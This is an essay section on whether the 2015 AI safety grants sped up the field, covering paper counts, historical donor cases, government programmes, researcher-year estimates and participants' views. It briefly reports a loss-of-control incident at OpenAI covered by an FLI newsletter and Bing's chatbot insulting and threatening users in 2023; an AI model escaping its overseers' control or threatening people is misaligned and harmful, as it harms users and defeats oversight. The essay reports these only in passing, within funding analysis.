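AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, is the closest thing to a comparison group. Its papers appear at the same conferences, but it had different donors. According to AI Impacts, the MIT Media Lab announced a $27 million centre in early 2017, reportedly funded by the Knight Foundation and the founders of LinkedIn and eBay to work on the ethics and governance of AI. That was more than all the early safety grants outside OpenAI combined.

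In 2020, five years after the 2015 grant round, the conferences in Silva's count accepted 34 safety papers and 318 ethics papers, although ethics research had received almost none of the early safety grants. Ethics researchers could study products already in use. One well-known study had found that face-analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and another that a hospital algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care. The comparison supports the view that visible failures can create a field quickly.

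But over the next five years, ethics stayed at between 5 and 7 per cent of papers while safety's share rose about 13-fold. If growing concern about AI in general had caused safety's rise, ethics should have risen as well. The cause must be something that affected safety much more than ethics.

Safety's dominance may be due to money, since safety donors were giving far more by then. It may also be due to demand from companies. Training a chatbot to behave and searching for ways to make it misbehave both help a company sell it, whereas an audit that finds discrimination mostly causes the company trouble. Timnit Gebru, a leading ethics researcher, lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models. Silva's method may also have inflated safety's share, because it counted attacks on large language models as safety research. Silva attributes safety's dominance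 to political and monetary influence, but counts of papers can't distinguish that influence from commercial demand.

Whichever explanation is right, the early grants are unlikely to explain the gap, because it opened after they had ended. They could have contributed only indirectly, through the people and organisations that later donors and companies paid. The comparison also slightly favours safety, because ethics was already established by 2020. Although ethics papers kept a steady share of the total, the total grew, so there were nearly four times as many of them in 2025 as in 2020.

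### How often donors start fields

Older fields are also evidence of what a donor can do. Muehlhauser studied eight of them in some detail, counting law and economics as part of the conservative legal movement.

| Field | What donors did | How much it seems to have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Paid for the first centres, with $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s | The field would probably have grown much more slowly |
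| American geriatrics | One foundation made 560 grants worth $451 million by 2012 | The field would have grown much more slowly |
| Conservative legal movement | Gave law and economics at least $4.45 million in 1985–89, among much else | Large, after some early failures |
| Neoliberalism | Business and wealthy supporters funded it for decades | Large, with a great deal of luck |
| Environmentalism | Gave seed money to nearly every new organisation | Moderate, since most of the growth came from the grassroots |
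| Animal advocacy | Many small donors, with no dominant one | No single donor decided its growth |
| Cryonics | Kept it going | It stayed tiny |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Kept it going | It stayed tiny |

Large donors seem to have greatly sped up the growth of four of the eight fields. No donor created any of them before scholars or activists had taken up the subject. Geriatrics already had journals, textbooks and professional societies when the Hartford Foundation arrived in the early 1980s. Bioethics had a handful of theologians and philosophers who were already writing about medicine.

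The success rate of four in eight can't be applied to other fields, because Muehlhauser chose cases that resembled AI safety in 2016 and that historians had covered well. He read quickly about most of them, and spent under ten hours on the conservative legal movement. The cases are more useful for learning how donors succeeded than for estimating how often they do.

Bioethics is the closest parallel. The first centres opened around 1970, and for some years they mostly held meetings and published. Then government commissions and courts needed experts on medical ethics, and the bioethicists were the only group that had prepared. Neoliberal economists also had ideas ready when the economic crises of the 1970s discredited their rivals. The release of ChatGPT could have created a similar demand for AI safety experts. On this view, the early grants prepared the field for that demand, and their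 effect should not be expected to show before it arrived.

Two differences weaken the parallel with bioethics. Bioethics donors spent roughly $50 million to $100 million in 2016 dollars, whereas the early safety grants outside OpenAI came to $22 million. American doctors had also largely abandoned medical ethics, which left the subject to outsiders. In Europe, where doctors kept control of it, bioethicists had much less influence. AI companies did not leave safety to outsiders, and the field today looks more like the European case, with much of the influence inside the companies.

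### Government money

Governments might have funded safety research even if no donor had. Four cases are relevant, two from around the time of the early grants and two from 2023.

Russell recommended wording that the National Science Foundation (NSF) included in its call for research on systems that monitor and assess themselves, part of its Robust Intelligence programme. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him might have more influence over what agencies fund than it had expected. Wording in a government call can direct a budget larger than a donor's own, at no cost to the donor. But the programme already existed, and an NSF programme director had approached Russell partly because of the open letter, so the early grants deserve little of the credit.

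DARPA's explainable AI programme, announced in 2016, reportedly had a budget of $70 million or more, which is above the total of all the early grants. Whether or not the publicity of the 2015 round played a part, the programme would very likely have happened anyway, because DARPA wanted soldiers and intelligence analysts to know when to trust a machine's advice. It shows that a government will pay for research close to AI safety when it needs the result. It is less clear how much of the programme was AI safety research, because Silva's definition classes explanations of narrow systems as reliability instead.

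In 2023 the NSF launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, its first large programme with safety in the title. Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the money and the NSF supplied the rest. The NSF committed its share eight years after FLI's first call for proposals, and only with a private partner. This suggests a purely public programme would have come later still, or been smaller.

The British government's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the best example of large-scale government action. It needed ChatGPT to make the subject urgent, as well as people to hire and an argument for hiring them. Irving became its chief scientist. Six months before it opened, Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety had published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear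 war. Without the people who worried about advanced AI, Britain might still have set up an institute to test AI models, but it would probably have tested them for other things.

### How many researcher-years the grants added

If the grants mainly brought the field forward, a simple model can turn the delay into an amount of research. Suppose that without them the number of technical safety researchers would have stayed at its 2015 level, N₀, for *d* years, and then grown along the same path as the real field. By any later date the delayed field has had all the same years of growth except the last *d*, plus *d* extra years at its starting size. So

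researcher-years added = (total researchers in each of the last *d* years) − *d* × N₀.

The September 2025 headcount was about 620 technical FTEs, after growth of 26 per cent a year since 2022. Extending that growth backwards gives 492 in 2024, 391 in 2023, 310 in 2022 and so on. A reasonable starting headcount (N₀) is about ten, made up of MIRI's researchers and the two or three at companies.

A second version of the model accounts for ChatGPT. If ChatGPT would have drawn people into the field regardless of what came before, a field delayed by the lack of grants might have caught up by the start of 2023, and the grants would have added nothing after that.

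| Delay without the grants | Researcher-years added, if the delay lasted to 2025 | If the field caught up after 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 610 | 300 |
| Three years | 1,470 | 720 |
| Five years | 2,010 | 980 |

Most of the researcher-years in the first column fall after 2020, because the field was so small before then. Extending the growth backwards probably overstates the field's early size, which slightly inflates the second column. Neither column includes people who work on policy.

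Spending gives a rough idea of which row is right. FLI's grantees spent about $2.5 million of the field's $6.6 million in 2016. Without that money, the field would have spent about $4.1 million, still more than the $3.3 million it spent in 2015. Since total spending doubled that year, the field would have been about eight months behind. The delay would have been longer if the round also drew in other money and people, and shorter if other donors had stepped in. Of the three rows, a delay of about one year is the most likely, three years is possible, and five seems very unlikely.

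The cost of the grants helps test how long the field would have been delayed without them. At $150,000 per researcher per year, the $22 million outside OpenAI would directly pay for about 150 researcher-years. A one-year delay implies that the grants added two to four times as many, so each researcher they paid for must have brought in at least one more. That is believable for a round that made the subject respectable and for a centre that trained students. A five-year delay requires a multiple of 7 to 13, and nothing in the careers of the grantees or their students suggests an effect that large.

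An early researcher-year may also be worth less than a later one. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano gave the argument he found most compelling against his work's impact, which was that most of the research meant to follow RLHF did not work well on models the size of GPT-3. It seems to have started working only on later models. He had expected some of it to work on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones it turned out to need. If much of the safety research of 2017–2020 was also too early, the researcher-years in the table overstate what the grants achieved, except where those researchers taught the people who did the later work.

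## What the participants and their critics say now

If the early grants brought AI safety research forward by about a year, the people who gave and received the money should have noticed. Several have since given their views, though nearly all have a stake in the answer. The professors who took a grant and then returned to their old subjects have less reason than most to flatter the funders, but they seem not to have published any assessments.

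### The funders

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) declared success before its grantees had done much work. In *2015*, a review of the year for FLI's newsletter, Conn (2015) wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the Puerto Rico conference, and that essentially everyone there had signed the open letter by its end. But the attendees had accepted an invitation to discuss AI safety, so they were easy to persuade. Tegmark, echoing a recent *Washington Post* article, was delighted that the movement had gone mainstream, but he said so in FLI's *Making a Difference*, a report written partly for donors, where there was little encouragement to express doubt.

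FLI sounds much less content now and worries about what AI companies are doing. In October 2025 it published a statement, which Russell signed, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. FLI's newsletter of 1 August 2026, "The most urgent warning shot yet", covered a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI and a request from more than 1,000 employees of AI companies for a way to slow down. Tegmark does not seem to have published a new verdict on the 2015 round, but by his standard of 2015, the movement is more mainstream than ever.

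Open Philanthropy's opinion cooled sooner. In 2016 it wrote that the Puerto Rico conference seemed to have led many prominent people to take the risks more seriously, and that FLI's call had drawn unexpectedly many strong proposals. It was less sure that FLI's skill at attracting attention would be useful on subjects other than AI. In its April 2017 review it played down its own contribution to the round. Neither Dewey nor Lempel, whose impressions the review reported, seems to have published a later judgment, which is unfortunate because they know which projects the review left unnamed.

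*The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026) is the closest thing to a current view from the same funder. Asya Bergal joined in 2021 and split her time between technical safety grants and "capacity building", meaning programmes that bring people into the field. She came to think capacity building was several times as valuable, perhaps ten times, and moved to it full-time. She thinks the gap has since narrowed because there are now better technical projects to fund. Her team gave away over $150 million in 2025 and she was writing partly to recruit, so she is hardly neutral. Still, her preference for reaching people early is consistent with what happened to the established researchers FLI funded.

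Musk regrets giving OpenAI $38 million, but he does not seem to have expressed any regret about his gift to FLI, which was just over a quarter of that amount. In April 2026 Musk, who owns a rival AI company, testified in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its promise to remain a non-profit. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*, he said, "I was a fool who provided them free funding to create a startup." Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* reported that the lawyers disputed how much AI safety had mattered to him. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict against him and dismissed his claims. His complaint also applies to Open Philanthropy's $30 million, which went to OpenAI while it was purely a non-profit.

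### The recipients

Russell's published accounts of CHAI are mostly progress reports, and people writing those have a reason to say the money helped. When FHI closed, it said it had helped start several fields, including AI alignment, AI governance and effective altruism. The claim is fair, but much of it rests on work from before the 2015 round, including *Superintelligence*. Bostrom has complained about the university rather than the funding.

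Paul Christiano, a grantee, has been more candid than the others. He has published a numerical estimate of how much his own research may have sped up the development of dangerous AI, though he had no obvious reason to.

### A sceptic who changed his mind

In the summer of 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism conference expecting to hear about malaria nets, and found most people talking about AI. He wrote in Vox that he feared a movement that could greatly help the world's poorest people was getting distracted by a technology that did not exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews writes that it is extremely obvious he was wrong.

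He had assumed that mainstream computer scientists and financial institutions would have reacted if the danger were serious. He now thinks those institutions are poor at prediction. The people he met in 2015 did better. He names Chris Olah, who more or less founded the study of the inner workings of neural networks and co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shapes the character of Anthropic's model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research. He also mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner, who forecast in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. It is on course for $650 billion to $700 billion.

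Matthews says in the post that he now works for Coefficient Giving, and he thanks two of its grantmakers for their comments. His change of mind is probably sincere, since he had publicly committed himself to the opposite view, but he is no longer an outsider.

His memories are also poor evidence of what the early grants achieved. The conference's main panel was Musk, Bostrom, Russell and MIRI's Nate Soares. Musk had paid for the 2015 round, and the other three worked at institutions that had just won awards from it. But FLI had announced the awards only weeks before, so the people who impressed Matthews had reached their views without that money. Olah and Askell later worked at OpenAI, and Shlegeris at MIRI, so the early money may have paid for some of their work there.

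Matthews's readers pointed out that foreseeing AI's progress is different from making it safer. One argued that companies would have studied and controlled their models anyway, because customers don't want a product that nobody understands, and that films had spread the fear of intelligent machines decades earlier. The point about films is weak, since hardly anyone was researching the problem in 2014 despite them, but the commercial point is better. Another reader replied by listing achievements, including better-staffed government safety institutes, independent testers such as METR, and training programmes such as MATS. A third objected that these are means to safety, and that nobody had yet shown they reduce the danger.

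### What drew people in

Open Philanthropy has twice surveyed people about what influenced their careers. The autumn 2020 survey covered 217 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work, chosen for its effect on the far future, which includes much of AI safety. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, thought most of the influences they reported dated from 2015 to 2018, nearly the same years as the early grants.

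Rose sorted the top influences into two tiers. The first contained the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university effective altruism groups, FHI, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. The second contained OpenAI, CFAR and the forum LessWrong. FHI, OpenAI and CFAR had all received early grants, and the Centre for Effective Altruism had employed a 2015 grantee, Owen Cotton-Barratt. FLI and CHAI are in neither tier. The writings of a few individuals had as much influence as organisations, which supports those who date the field's growth from *Superintelligence*.

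The survey has serious limits. Open Philanthropy chose the respondents for their promise and knew who they were, so it heard almost entirely from people who had stayed in the field. Respondents also seem to have been polite, since Open Philanthropy came first or second when they rated a list of influences but 13th or 15th when they had to name their own. OpenAI did well largely because its employees said working there had helped them.

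A second survey, in 2023, asked 329 people to name their four most important influences. According to Bergal, 25 per cent named a university group, 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours, 11 per cent named Yudkowsky's writing and 3 per cent, nine people, named FHI. CHAI, FLI and MIRI do not appear in her table, though it lists influences that only five people named. By 2023 the early grants played very little direct part in bringing people into this line of work.

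Their indirect influence may have been larger. Bergal also collected the stories of eight people whose work she admires, and five of them had some contact with people or ideas from FHI or CHAI. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing organisation Apollo, received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. Two others read *The Precipice* by FHI's Toby Ord, a fourth held a fellowship at GovAI, and a fifth learned machine learning with Stephen Casper, who worked at CHAI. However, neither *Superintelligence* nor GovAI began because of the early grants.

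### A small circle of donors

Shazeda Ahmed, who researches how ideas about AI spread and whom they serve, studied the same kind of recruitment from the outside with her colleagues in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They described four ways the field passes on its ideas: careers advice and online forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their findings by describing a close-knit community that relies heavily on trust and reputation, has an outsized influence on policy, and risks having everyone think alike.

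Bergal and Ahmed largely agree that friends, retreats and workshops influence people. Bergal reports that they change people's careers, and wants more of them. Ahmed thinks they are how a small community reproduces its beliefs. She has no grants to defend, though scholars of AI's present-day harms compete with safety researchers for attention.

The criticism fits the years after 2017 better than the 2015 round. In that round, FLI tried to bring in new people by holding an open competition and choosing mostly applicants from other specialties, but few of them stayed. Open Philanthropy and its allies paid for most of what followed.

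Silva is harsher, calling the community insular and saying it developed mainly outside universities. Silva also cites Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the community's ideas through transhumanism and effective altruism to a second wave of eugenics. This history is relevant to the motives of some founders and donors, but it is much less useful for judging a paper on detecting errors in a model. The claim about universities is becoming outdated, since university researchers must have written many of the recent papers in Silva's count.

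Some people closer to the field accept part of the criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, researchers escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, one of Coefficient Giving's larger grantees, so the same donor helped pay for this criticism.

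### Did the money speed up the race?

The most serious charge is that early safety money and attention helped to create the danger they were meant to prevent. The blogger henryaj, an effective altruist since about 2013, made this charge in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a July 2026 reply to Matthews. He compares worried AI researchers to virologists whose experiments may have started a pandemic. People who feared AI developed RLHF, which made language models useful to the public. They also worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power, and so made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one. Dario Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 processors of a new Microsoft supercomputer for a single language model when many of his colleagues were sceptical. henryaj concedes that all this might have happened anyway.

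Critics' main example is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. OpenAI reportedly received about $130 million in donations, far less than the $1 billion pledged, so the grant was more than a fifth of the total. The grant also signaled to worried researchers that OpenAI was a respectable place to work. But OpenAI was already 15 months old when it received the grant, so the money did not start the race. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, before OpenAI trained GPT-3. The grant could have helped OpenAI through the years when it had less money, but it paid for little of the scaling.

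Holden Karnofsky answered the charge in a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought it "highly debatable" that OpenAI had been a negative force, and said that much of the grant's value came from taking part in OpenAI's early decisions. He was defending his own grant, and he was already married to a co-founder of Anthropic.

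In an online debate that year, another defender of the grant argued that the money mattered far less than the people. He guessed that people worried about AI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. Most of them would have worked there without the grant. He still thought the grant might be the best Open Philanthropy had made, because it bought influence over OpenAI's safety work. A commenter on *EA meta funding landscape report* thought that 80,000 Hours was probably more responsible than any other organisation for the effective altruists who now make AI more capable. 80,000 Hours, the top influence in Open Philanthropy's surveys, may therefore have helped both AI safety and AI capabilities.

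Christiano's estimate is much lower. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent while he was there, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI progress, but not in the top ten. He also pointed out that Google researchers with no safety motive had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

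Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He thought ChatGPT, which he credited mostly to RLHF, had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano accepted the $10 billion figure once Habryka explained that he was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the money would do three to five times as much harm as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

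They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model trained with RLHF and an earlier one tuned on examples that people had rated highly, and he thought the improvement was real but modest. He gave more credit to the free, simple chat interface. A later commenter pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023 and apparently had not had the same training. If so, ChatGPT needed RLHF to avoid similar embarrassments, but the claim about Bing's training was an outsider's guess.

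One commenter told Christiano that his work had achieved nothing if RLHF was coming anyway, and had done harm if it wasn't. Christiano replied that doing something sooner has real effects, good and bad, that have to be weighed against each other. The same applies to the early grants. Anyone who excuses them on the grounds that AI would have advanced just as fast without them should be equally cautious about crediting them with research that would also have happened anyway.

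By a rough calculation, the grants would have to speed up AI by about a year to cancel their benefit to safety research, or by about six months if the field would have caught up after ChatGPT without them. This assumes the grants brought safety research forward by a year, which added about 610 researcher-years by 2025 in the first case and about 300 in the second. If dangerous AI arrives a year early, safety researchers lose a year of work at the field's largest size, which was about 620 people in 2025.

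The six-month threshold would shrink as the field grew. If the field keeps growing by 26 per cent a year, it will have nearly 2,000 technical researchers by 2030, and losing eight weeks of their work would cancel 300 researcher-years. Christiano's estimate of a few days is well below all of these thresholds, while a speed-up of six months to three years could exceed any of them. The calculation treats every researcher-year as equal, but if research on more advanced systems is worth more, as Christiano believes, a smaller speed-up would be enough to do net harm.

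### Agreement and disagreement

| Who | Date | Stake | What success would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015, then 2025–26 | Ran the 2015 round | At first, researchers taking the risks seriously; now, companies holding back |
| Bergal | 2026 | Makes the grants | More able people working on the problem |
| Matthews | 2026 | Works for the funder | Having taken AI seriously early |
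| Christiano | 2023 | Won a 2015 award and worked on RLHF | Methods that later safety research can build on |
| henryaj | 2026 | Long-standing effective altruist | A slower race |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 2024 | Study the field from outside | More voices in deciding what AI is for |

Hardly anyone on either side denies that a field now exists, or that a fairly small group of people and donors did much to build it. Bergal, Ahmed and henryaj would all trace the group's influence to the people it recruited and where they went to work. None of them gives much weight to the research projects that received most of FLI's money.

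The main factual dispute is whether the OpenAI grant sped up AI development by days or by years, because the two answers lead to opposite verdicts on the grant. This is hard to settle because it depends on what Google and others would have built if OpenAI had been weaker. A smaller dispute, over what Karnofsky achieved on OpenAI's board, could be settled if OpenAI or Open Philanthropy published the records.

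Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. If the number of safety researchers doubled again and they all came through the same few programmes, Bergal would probably be pleased, and Ahmed would think the problem had got worse. henryaj would first want to know how many had joined the companies in the race.
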